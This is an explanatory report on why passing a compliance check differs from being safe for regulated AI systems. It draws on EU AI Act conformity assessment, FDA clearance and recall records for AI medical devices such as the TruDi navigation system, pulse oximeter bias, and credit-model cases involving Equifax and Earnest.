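# Compliance and actual safety in regulated AI systems

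## What is the difference between a compliant AI system and a safe one?

An AI system is compliant when it meets the requirements that a law, a regulator or a technical standard sets for it. It is safe when the risk of harm in actual use is acceptably low. Regulators of medical devices, banks and online platforms expect systems that meet their requirements to hurt fewer people, and they are often right. But an assessor decides whether a system complies by comparing the system, its documents and its maker's procedures with the written requirements. Judging its safety requires finding out what happens to patients, borrowers and users, including in circumstances that no one considered when writing those requirements.

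Comparing a system with written requirements is usually called conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that EU law defines this broadly, as demonstrating whether a product, process, service, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. Because the assessment covers only specified requirements, an assessor can do flawless work and still tell a hospital nothing about a hazard that the requirements leave out.

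A widely used definition of safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft standards. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that a society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. A safe system may therefore still injure someone. People who agree on a system's error rates may also disagree about whether it is safe, because they would tolerate different rates. Under the guide, harm means only damage to health, property or the environment. A bank that refuses a creditworthy borrower causes no such damage, so credit scoring and content moderation need a broader definition of harm. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, partly provides one by covering fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

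Suppose a company builds a model that ranks patients in a hospital's emergency department by urgency. Under the Act's definitions, set out in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, the company is the provider because it develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, which here is ranking the adults and children who arrive at the department. The company's quality management system is its set of documented procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting its products.

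A model in the Act's "high-risk" category must pass a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses it. Where the law requires an outside assessor, a notified body, which is an organisation that a state has designated for the task, carries out the assessment. If the company follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers.

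Suppose the model ranks patients accurately and meets every requirement that applies to it, but entering the data takes a nurse four minutes per patient. The model is then compliant but unsafe, because on crowded nights the queue grows and people deteriorate before they are ranked. The AI Act provides for such situations. Under *Article 82*, a national authority that finds a high-risk system compliant but still a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must order the operator to remove the risk.

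A safe system can also be non-compliant. A rival model ranks patients well and slows nobody down, but its maker has forgotten to enter it in the EU's database. The European Commission's text of *Article 83* lists this lapse under "formal non-compliance". If the maker does not correct it, the authority must restrict the product or take it off the market, even though the lapse harms no patient. The same list includes missing technical documentation, which can affect safety because an investigator may struggle to find a fault without it.

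### Five kinds of pass

People say "certified" of systems that have passed very different examinations.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical devices through a route called 510(k), in which its staff determine whether a new device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate" that is already legally on the market. In an explanation archived in 2009, the FDA defined this as being at least as safe and effective as the predicate, and added that its staff decide on the information the applicant submits and do not inspect the applicant's facilities beforehand. How much a hospital can rely on equivalence depends on how good the predicate was. Under the FDA (2012) regulations, a finding of equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval", and a company that gives the impression of approval because of the finding is misbranding its device.

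A provider affixes the CE mark to indicate that its AI system conforms to the AI Act and to any other EU product law that requires the mark. The mark rests on a conformity assessment, which the provider either carries out itself (internal control) or undergoes with a notified body, depending on the system. In both cases, the mark is the provider's own assertion. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, warn providers that the mark does not protect them against product liability. They add that in many cases a completed assessment will not justify the conclusion that the system meets all mandatory safety requirements.

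Management-system certification concerns the organisation. A certification body audits a company's procedures against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI, and asserts that they conform. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, separate controls, such as governance, documentation and quality procedures, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. A management-system certificate rests mainly on controls. Its certifiers work under their own standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and Jacobs and colleagues point out that accreditation under it does not by itself make a body competent to assess technical systems. A hospital that buys the triage model because its maker holds such a certificate knows that the company has a procedure for testing, but not how the model performed.

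Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the largest platforms and search engines must hire an independent firm to audit them at least once a year. The auditor examines whether the platform met each of its obligations and gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each one. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) calls for "high, but not absolute" confidence that the auditor has overlooked no misstatement. It also requires auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform itself uses to monitor its compliance. If a platform meets its benchmarks but the auditor has doubts about them, the conclusion should still be "positive with comments", which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, summarises as compliance met, with remarks or suggestions. These conclusions cover compliance with obligations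 and do not establish whether users see less harmful content as a result.

Internal model validation stays inside the company. A bank's own experts, or outsiders it hires, examine a model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor its performance. They assert that the model performs as expected for its use, within limits they describe. In April 2026, American banking regulators restated their expectations in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", such as financial loss, errors in financial statements and flawed management decisions. A validator using that definition can do careful work without ever asking whether the model treated applicants fairly. The guidance is also not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing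 from it, though they may do so for unsafe practices or breaches of law.

### Four ways harm can follow a pass

Passing an assessment is evidence that a system complies with its requirements, but that evidence can be misleading. When a system that passed causes harm, it may have met requirements that were too weak, or it may never have met them.

The slow triage model is an example of a missing requirement. No rule covered the harm that occurred, because nobody had limited how long data entry could take. Drafters leave some of these gaps by oversight and others on purpose. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, a provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, but only those it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A hospital's shortage of nurses is unlikely to qualify. Laws that predate AI also have gaps. According to a passage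 in the AI Act's preamble cited by Jacobs and colleagues, the existing law on machinery and medical devices "does not deal with risks specific to AI systems".

An untested requirement is one that covers the harm but that nobody has tested adequately. Suppose the triage model must be accurate for every group in its intended purpose, including infants. The company sets a pass mark of 94 per cent correct rankings, and infants make up 1 per cent of the test patients. The model ranks 95 per cent of the other patients correctly but only 60 per cent of the infants. Its overall score is 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 60, or 94.65 per cent, so it passes. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. This stops a company from lowering the pass mark after a bad result, but does less to stop it from choosing an average that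 barely reflects the results for infants.

False evidence means that the assessor relied on records or results that were wrong. For example, the company might test its model on a hospital archive that lists patients as discharged alive when they had transferred elsewhere and died there. If the model ranks these patients as non-urgent, the rankings appear correct and the model gets an excellent score. The error in this case is unintentional, but false evidence also includes deliberate falsification, and an assessor who sees only the finished test report may be unable to tell which occurred.

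Sometimes a system deserved to pass its assessment, but a later change in the system, its users or its surroundings means the result no longer holds. For example, the company may retrain the triage model, new staff may start to follow its rankings without looking at the patient, or an epidemic may fill the department with people unlike any in the test data. For systems that keep learning or whose workings are opaque, Jacobs and colleagues consider an examination of the product alone inconclusive, because so much depends on how the organisation behind it handles changes and surprises. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but Article 3 defines that as a change to the AI system, so an epidemic that changes only the patients does not count.

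One injury can have several of these causes at once. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A more diligent auditor will catch false evidence and may catch an untested requirement, but cannot enforce a rule that nobody has written or catch a failure caused by conditions that change after the audit, as in an epidemic.

### When a case counts against a certificate

Critics of a certification scheme tend to argue from individual cases. For a case to count against a certificate, they must show that the system passed the check, that it contributed to a harm, and that the check could have prevented that harm.

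A pass on a compliance check counts only if it came before the harm and applies to the version and use in question. A certificate for the company's management system doesn't cover its triage model. Harm also has to be more than a poor result. A study in which the model ranks old records badly shows a hazard, which is a good reason for concern, but no patient has been harmed by it.

Whether the model contributed to the harm is often the hardest thing to establish, since emergency patients are ill before any model ranks them. The AI Act sets a deliberately low threshold for reporting, as its definition of a serious incident includes malfunctions that lead to harm "directly or indirectly". A case against a certificate must also give some reason to think that the patient would have fared better if the model had ranked her correctly, or if a nurse had done the ranking alone.

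What the case counts against also depends on what the check could have done. If the notified body had the infants' results in its files and overlooked them, the case counts against the notified body. If no requirement covered the harm, the assessor may have done everything right, and the case counts against the rule, provided someone could reasonably have written a better one. If the certifier audited only procedures, a model error counts mostly against whoever mistook the certificate for a statement about the model.

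Even a case that shows all this does not prove that the check as a whole failed, because none of these checks guarantees zero risk. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable". The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators accept that material model risk can remain after rigorous validation, and that even a sound, accurate model becomes risky when people misapply it.

Injury reports cannot show how much harm the check prevented, because they can at best give the rate of harm with the check in place. Suppose that the triage model ranks 100,000 patients a year and that its errors harm ten of them. If the company would otherwise have sold a version that harmed fifty, the check prevented four-fifths of the harm. If that version would have harmed eleven, the check prevented only one-eleventh. The share of harm prevented is 1 − r₁/r₀, where r₁ is the rate of harm with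 the check and r₀ is the rate without it.

The rate of harm among unassessed high-risk systems is usually unknown. Where the law requires every high-risk system to pass an assessment before sale, there is no lawful market in unassessed ones to compare against. Systems outside the high-risk category are a poor substitute because legislators exempted them, expecting them to do less harm. A comparison with the years before the rule cannot easily isolate the effect of the assessment, because much else in AI has also changed.

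This argument would excuse any check if taken too far, since a defender can always imagine that things would have been worse without it. A single well-documented case can still prove a particular fault, such as an assessor accepting an average score when the rule required accuracy for infants. To learn how often assessors make that mistake, an investigator would also have to examine the files of systems that harmed nobody.

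## How have cleared medical AI devices been linked to patient harm?

Medicine has the most complete public records of what happens to AI systems after they pass an assessment, because the FDA publishes its clearance decisions, makers' recalls, and reports of injuries and malfunctions. Researchers and journalists have used these records to link cleared AI devices to hundreds of malfunctions and recalls and to a few dozen injuries. They have had much less success showing that the AI caused an injury or working out how often it does.

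### What a maker must show for a 510(k) clearance

A maker that wants 510(k) clearance first chooses a predicate, an older device that must have the same intended use as the new one. If the new device also works in the same way, the maker can use a comparison and some routine tests to argue that the two are substantially equivalent. If the technology differs, the maker must supply data to show equivalence, and the differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. FDA staff review the file and may ask for more information. If they agree that the devices are substantially equivalent, they send a letter that lets the maker sell the new device, which can then serve as the predicate for another.

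Lee, Kramer and colleagues point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that 510(k) clearance does not require prospective testing on people, so many AI devices reach the market with little or no clinical evaluation. The data supporting a clearance often come from laboratory bench tests.

Two other routes have stricter requirements. De Novo review is for a new kind of device that poses low to moderate risk and has no suitable predicate. The maker must show that the device's own benefits outweigh its risks, and the FDA sets conditions that later devices of the same kind must meet. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, and the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective, normally with clinical trials. Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA authorised between September 1995 and July 2023, 668 went through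 510(k), only 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval. About a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) trace back through their predicates to devices that contained no AI, and comparing them with those older devices reveals little about how well the AI works.

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. A pad generates a magnetic field, a sensor in the instrument's tip detects it, and a screen shows the tip's position on a scan taken before the operation. Only thin bone separates parts of the sinuses from the brain, the eyes and the carotid arteries, so an error of a few millimetres can cause serious injury.

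The FDA cleared version 2 in January 2020. In the public summary, reproduced by the medical software consultancy Innolitics, the applicant, Johnson & Johnson's Biosense Webster unit, named two predicates: an earlier navigation system sold by its sister company Acclarent and a rival system made by Fiagon. Acclarent's earlier system was for sinus procedures only. Version 2 added surgery at the base of the skull, which Fiagon's system already covered. Biosense Webster supported the wider use with bench tests and also tested the system on cadavers. In a simulated operation, the location error was 0.63 mm for Acclarent's earlier system, 1.79 mm for Fiagon's and 1.1 mm for version 2, which the FDA accepted as equivalent to the predicates.

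Version 3 followed in July 2023, with version 2 as its predicate. According to the summary on Innolitics' site, Biosense Webster compared the positions TruDi displayed with those of a highly accurate robot, tested the software and electrical safety, and simulated an operation again. The company submitted no clinical data, and the FDA cleared the device four weeks after receiving the application. The simulated error was 1.2 mm, within the 2 mm specification but nearly double the 0.63 mm recorded for version 1. The increase shows how a device can differ more and more from its early versions when reviewers compare each version only with the one before it. It does not show that TruDi had become dangerous, because all three versions' errors were within the specification and the test set-ups may have differed.

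How closely anyone examines such a file also depends on staffing. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) cites agency insiders who said the FDA's main unit for assessing AI in medical imaging lost about 15 of its 40 scientists to layoffs and departures in early 2025. Those scientists had tried to "break" the AI models that makers submitted. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled since. The health department, which includes the FDA, replied that the agency holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product.

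### The TruDi injuries

In September 2021, between the two clearances, Acclarent launched AI software for TruDi. The company said the software used a machine-learning algorithm to make surgical planning and navigation reliable and efficient (Acclarent, 2021). The software identifies structures in the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

The public files do not show which clearance, if any, covered this software. The FDA had cleared version 2 twenty months before the launch. The summary for version 3 lists software improvements, including a display of the path to the target and manual editing of the anatomical segments, but does not mention machine learning. A manufacturer may also change a cleared device without a new application if the change could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if the FDA approved the change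 in advance.

Version 3 is also missing from the entries for its clearance date in the FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. FDA staff compile the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and they warn that it is incomplete. Researchers who use it to study the safety of medical AI can therefore miss devices whose makers did not use those terms.

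The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury during the approximately three years that TruDi, a surgical navigation system, was on sale before Acclarent added AI. Reuters counted at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events between the launch of the AI version and November 2025, with at least ten people reportedly injured. Most of the injury reports describe TruDi showing surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, another's skull was punctured at the base, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

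The two stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a balloon procedure to widen a sinus opening in June 2022. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, who injured a carotid artery, and that the injury led to a clot and a stroke. Donna Fernihough alleges that a carotid artery burst during the same kind of operation in May 2023 and that she had a stroke that day. The same surgeon performed both operations. He received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi.

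Fernihough also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted the AI "as a marketing tool", that the surgeon warned the company of unresolved problems, and that the company set a goal of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the technology. Reuters could not establish whether the surgeon gave that warning, and a court order keeps the supporting documents secret.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. The version 2 application lists Biosense Webster's Israeli company as the physical manufacturer and Acclarent as the distributor. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. Both suits were still in progress in February 2026, and no later ruling, settlement or trial is known.

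The court papers show how hard it is to determine the cause. Before suing, Ralph asked to question Acclarent under oath. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Justice Walker, 2024) lists three explanations Ralph was considering: negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation, and a defect in the device, particularly in its AI. Her lawyer told the trial court that the evidence from the surgeon and the monitoring company was inconclusive about the cause. The appeals court refused her request because she had not shown that the benefit of questioning Acclarent outweighed the burden on the company. It did not decide whether TruDi was defective.

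The evidence is firmer for a fault in one version of TruDi's software. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), Acclarent told customers in September 2023 that the screen could show the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, somewhere other than its true position. The company listed fluid leaks, visual impairment and damage to the skull base among the possible consequences. The recall covered 141 systems, and Acclarent corrected the fault with new software. The FDA attributed the fault to a software design change and did not mention AI. Ralph and Fernihough had balloon procedures, so this fault does not explain their injuries.

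The curette fault clearly resulted from a later change, a software revision made after the FDA had cleared version 2. The alleged AI injuries can't be classified without facts that are not public. If the AI misled the surgeon and no clearance covered it, they also belong under later change. If a clearance did cover it, an untested requirement is the likelier explanation, because the published bench tests measured how accurately TruDi locates an instrument, and a system can locate an instrument accurately but mislabel the artery beside it. Reuters describes no allegations of false evidence like that produced by the French company PIP, which hid the silicone in its breast implants from inspectors.

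### Why injury reports do not give a rate

The FDA cautions that reports of this kind cannot establish blame on their own, so the rise from eight reports to 100 does not prove that the AI was at fault. The reports go into a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that they learn of, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. Doctors and patients may report if they wish. The FDA also warns that reports often lack detail, that it redacts trade secrets, and that several reports may describe the same incident. Many incidents also go unreported.

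A report counts an event without revealing how many operations went well. Let n₀ and n₁ be the number of operations with TruDi before and after the AI arrived, and f₀ and f₁ the share of problems that people reported in each period. The true rate of problems then changed by a factor of

(100 ÷ 8) × (n₀ ÷ n₁) × (f₀ ÷ f₁).

If surgeons used TruDi equally often in both periods and reported the same share of problems, the number of problems per operation rose 12.5-fold. If they used it four times as often in the second period and reported twice as large a share, the rate rose only about 1.6-fold. Both increases are plausible for a device that was gaining customers and then became the subject of a recall and litigation. Reuters' figures include neither the number of operations nor the share of problems reported.

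The operations may also have become riskier, because version 2 extended TruDi to the base of the skull in 2020. Leaks of cerebrospinal fluid and damage to the carotid artery are known complications of surgery there, with or without a navigation system. The increase is a good reason to investigate TruDi, but an investigator would need the hospitals' records of operations.

Reports about other AI devices have similar problems. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 episodes and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to how the system displayed data, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some. In June 2025 someone reported that Sonio Detect, software for prenatal ultrasound, was mislabelling fetal body parts.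 Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report did not indicate a safety issue. None of these reports describes an injured patient, so they are at most evidence of a hazard.

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. Only 115, about 8 per cent, mention a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern cables and batteries, but they may also include AI errors that the person reporting could not have recognised. A missed tumour is harder to notice than a misplaced surgical instrument. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software did not flag it may never learn of the mistake, and if the patient's cancer is found two years later, people may not think to report the software.

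Researchers who linked the FDA's files for the 691 AI devices authorised by July 2023 found reports of 489 adverse events involving 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices had no reports, which could mean that they were harmless or that their errors went unnoticed.

### What recalls show about missing clinical tests

Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because a company has to acknowledge a fault before it corrects or removes a product. In November 2024, Lee and colleagues matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to the agency's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3 per cent) accounted for 182 recall events, counting each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event. The makers attributed 109 events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions. Seventy-nine events (43 per cent) occurred within a year of clearance.

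Lee and colleagues estimate that AI devices are recalled early at about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. This comparison measures how early recalls come, so it does not mean that AI devices are twice as likely to be faulty. In the linked files for the 691 devices, recalls and adverse events were less common than other researchers have reported for non-AI devices cleared through 510(k). However, those comparisons rely heavily on implants and surgical devices, which can injure a patient in more ways than software that reads scans.

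The 43 per cent probably overstates how far recalls cluster in the first year. A device cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a recall in its fourth year, so the study missed many late recalls. A few devices with many recalls can also shift the figure considerably. Lee and colleagues provide a better measure, which allows for the shorter history of newer devices. They estimate that 96.6 per cent of devices had no recall after one year, 93.5 per cent after three and 91.8 per cent after five. About 3.4 per cent of devices therefore had their first recall in the first year, compared with roughly 1.6 per cent a year over the next two years and 0.9 per cent a year over the two after that. Recalls do come early, which is consistent with clearance letting through faults that ordinary use soon exposes.

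Lee and colleagues compared recalls among devices whose public FDA summaries reported no validation, a test on existing data, or a prospective trial. Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, against 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 2.0 for those tested prospectively. After adjusting for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty, they estimated that the odds of any recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

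The kind of product could explain much of the difference in recalls between devices with and without clinical tests. The FDA's AI list includes whole MRI and CT scanners as well as programs that only analyse their images. A scanner has many more parts that can fail, and its maker may be able to get a new model cleared with bench tests alone. Adjusting for specialty does not separate the two, because both belong to radiology. Among the 691 devices in the linked files, some recalls were for problems that a clinical trial of the AI would not have prevented, including low battery life, a probe handle that might crack and lubricating grease that showed up on head scans.

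Being publicly traded was even more strongly associated with recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recall events, and their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. Publicly traded companies may also have more customers to discover faults and more staff to process recalls, so a private company's lack of recalls may partly reflect how few people use its product.

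Two later analyses had findings similar to those of Lee and colleagues. *PROACTIVE-AI* describes a model that predicts which devices their makers will recall, and the number of patients in clinical trials influenced its predictions more than any other factor. The model uses Lee and colleagues' dataset, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a cohort study, missing information on clinical performance studies was again among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. Few of the devices had been formally withdrawn from the market, because most recalls are corrections, like Acclarent's software update. A factor can help predict recalls without causing them, so neither analysis rules out the explanation that hardware is both less likely to be clinically tested and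 more likely to break.

All of this work also depends on what makers disclose. Of the summaries for the 691 devices, 323, or nearly half, did not report a study design. Only six devices had a reported randomised trial, and only three summaries gave patient outcomes. Daniel Windecker and colleagues, who reviewed 903 AI devices in 2025, found clinical performance studies reported for 505, or 56 per cent, while the makers of another 218 stated that they had conducted none. For the remaining 180 or so, outsiders cannot tell whether a study was done. The FDA notes that the public summaries leave out most of the information an application may contain, so a device with no reported study may still have had one.

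The recall studies show that AI devices without published clinical evidence have more recalls, which is reason enough for a hospital to ask the maker for its test results. If a clinical study would have revealed a diagnostic error but nobody ran one, the fault is an untested requirement. The counts do not show how many of the 109 diagnostic and measurement recalls had this cause, how many followed a later software update, or whether any patient was harmed.

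### Pulse oximeters and the average that hid an error

The pulse oximeter, which does not use AI, is the clearest case of an untested requirement in medical devices. It clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen levels by shining light through the skin. Doctors use the reading to decide who needs oxygen or a hospital bed. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, and the device is more likely to read too high in people with darker skin, which can make a dangerously ill patient appear well.

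In guidance from 2013, the FDA asked makers to test an oximeter on at least ten healthy volunteers, of whom at least two, or 15 per cent if that was more, should have dark skin. Makers compared each reading with a measurement from arterial blood and combined the differences into one figure, the root mean square error:

A = √(Σ(reading − blood measurement)² ÷ n),

where n is the number of paired measurements. For an ordinary finger clip, A had to be no more than 3 percentage points.

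Suppose a maker takes one measurement from each of ten volunteers. The device is off by 1.5 points for each of the eight people with light skin and reads 4 points too high for each of the two with dark skin. The overall error is √((8 × 1.5² + 2 × 4²) ÷ 10), or about 2.2 points, so the device passes comfortably. It would fail if judged only on the two volunteers with dark skin, for whom the error is 4 points. The maker has followed the guidance and included people with dark skin, but the overall error doesn't show how inaccurate the device is for them.

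In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared fairly reassuring oximeter readings of 92 to 96 per cent with blood samples taken from the same hospital patients at almost the same time. The true oxygen level was below 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6 per cent of those from white patients. Two years later, Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues found that readings that were too high were associated with delays in recognising that Black and Hispanic patients with COVID-19 qualified for treatment. It is still hard to prove that a wrong reading changed an individual patient's outcome, but the evidence is much stronger than for TruDi, because blood samples show how wrong each reading was and the comparison doesn't depend on anyone filing a report.

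The FDA warned doctors and patients about the problem in February 2021 and held advisory meetings on it in 2022 and 2024. In January 2025 it published draft guidance recommending that makers test oximeters on at least 150 people across a wide range of skin tones and check whether accuracy differs by skin tone. FDA guidance is not binding, so a maker may propose another way to show that its device is accurate, and oximeters cleared on the old figure can stay on sale.

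The same weakness is hard to rule out in medical AI. Makers reported checking for differences between groups of patients in only 60 of the 691 AI devices authorised by July 2023. They usually compared patients by sex or age, and one compared them by skin tone.

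## How have credit models that passed their checks harmed borrowers?

Credit models rarely have a product certificate. When an American lender calls its model sound, it usually means that its own validators tested the model, government examiners reviewed how the lender manages it, or a fair-lending test found no unlawful gap between groups of applicants. Harm is harder to detect than in medicine because a creditworthy person who is refused may never learn of the mistake, and lenders don't have to report wrong refusals the way device makers must report injuries. Most of the evidence of harm comes from settlements in which the company denies breaking the law.

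### The American rules in late 2026

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the model-risk guidance they had used since 2011. They expect the new version to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but still applies to other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It therefore covers a bank's ordinary machine-learning credit score. The guidance is non-binding and has a narrow audience. Of the four lenders and data companies discussed below, only Goldman Sachs ran its credit model as a bank.

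Fair-lending tests check for two kinds of discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Disparate treatment means basing a decision on race, sex or another protected characteristic, or on a close proxy for one. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice unjustifiably disadvantages a protected group. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, divides disparate impact into three questions: whether the model disproportionately harms a protected group, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and, if so, whether a less discriminatory model would serve that need too.

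A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed disparate impact from the federal regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports. Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the statute. Liability for disparate impact also survives under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, and Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders not to abandon the analysis. But a company that makes car loans in a state without such a law can now satisfy the CFPB with a model that nobody has tested for disparate impact.

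### What the impact ratio leaves out

The usual first test for disparate impact is the impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. A common threshold is 0.8, from a rule of thumb that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission developed for employment. Auditors of hiring software use the same ratio. A result below the threshold is a reason for the lender to investigate, but it does not prove discrimination.

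Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for a loan, and half of each group would repay it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Creditworthy applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Applicants approved | 500 | 400 |
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 450 | 300 |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 50 (10%) | 200 (40%) |
| Other applicants approved | 50 | 100 |

The model approves 50 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, so the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, and the model passes. Yet it is four times as likely to turn away a creditworthy person in group B as one in group A. The ratio doesn't show this because it counts all approvals, whether or not the borrower will repay. Group B's approvals include 100 people who will not repay. If the lender improved the model so that it refused those 100 and changed nothing else, the ratio would drop to 0.6 and the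 improved model would fail.

An accurate model can also fail. If it identified every creditworthy applicant in both groups, but only 350 people in group B were creditworthy, the ratio would be 0.7.

Ordinary validation may not find the 200 wrongly refused people either, because the lender sees repayments only from people it approved. A quarter of group B's approved borrowers would default (100 of 400), compared with a tenth of group A's (50 of 500), so a validator might conclude that the model was too generous to group B. To find the wrong refusals, the lender would have to lend to a sample of the people its model rejects, or find out whether they repaid loans from other lenders.

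### Equifax's coding error

A credit score can also be wrong when the model behind it is sound. Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, keeps records of people's debts and uses those records to calculate attributes, such as whether someone has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. It then applies scoring models, including FICO's, to those attributes and sells the scores to lenders.

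On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed the code on the server that runs these models. After the change, some attributes depended on a fixed date instead of the current one, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), so the models used wrong inputs. Equifax began to investigate five days later but did not fully fix the error until April 8, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024).

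The check in this case was a legal duty under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their information as accurate as possible. Nobody outside the bureau has to approve a code change. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into its live system. A bank could have validated a FICO score correctly in February and still have received wrong scores in March because of a later change at Equifax. The remedy in Pennsylvania addresses this problem by requiring Equifax to review and test, before release, any code change that it can reasonably expect to lower people's scores.

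Equifax's own analysis found that the error lowered more than 600,000 people's scores by at least 10 points, and 139,000 of them by 25 or more. The number who lost money is much less certain. A lower score hurts applicants only if it crosses a lender's cut-off or puts them in a more expensive price band, and the CFPB found only that thousands may have received worse terms. New York's attorney general concluded that lenders and insurers had charged some people more, according to Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*. Equifax estimated that the error lowered the scores of about 51,000 people seeking credit in Pennsylvania, but that estimate leaves out an unknown number of "soft" inquiries, which do not appear on a consumer's report. Neither the CFPB nor Pennsylvania published how many people lenders refused because of the error.

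A larger figure comes from a class action that Equifax agreed to settle for $100 million. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports that the class has about four million members and that a federal judge gave preliminary approval on August 17, 2026. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) defines the class as everyone for whom Equifax reported a score or attribute that the error had altered. That includes tiny changes and, on its wording, scores that went up. The class members therefore all had wrong data, but they did not necessarily pay more or go without a loan. If every member claimed, each would receive $25 before lawyers' fees and other costs.

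Equifax denies that it broke the law. In August 2022 it acknowledged that it had supplied wrong scores but denied that the error affected the information in credit reports, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). The CFPB found that Equifax had also sold some incorrect attributes, which other companies may have used to calculate more wrong scores. Equifax accepted the CFPB's order without admitting or denying those findings.

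### Earnest's missing tests

Earnest, a student lender, uses models to decide whom to approve and at what interest rate. Its written policy required its compliance officer to receive certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending policy. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the officer never received any. The attorney general also alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest denies the allegations but settled in July 2025 for $2.5 million.

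According to the attorney general, Earnest put its models into use without a fair-lending check. The law covered the alleged harm and the company had a procedure for preventing it, but by this account the company did not test whether the models met the requirement. An outsider who read only the policy would have thought the company was managing the risk.

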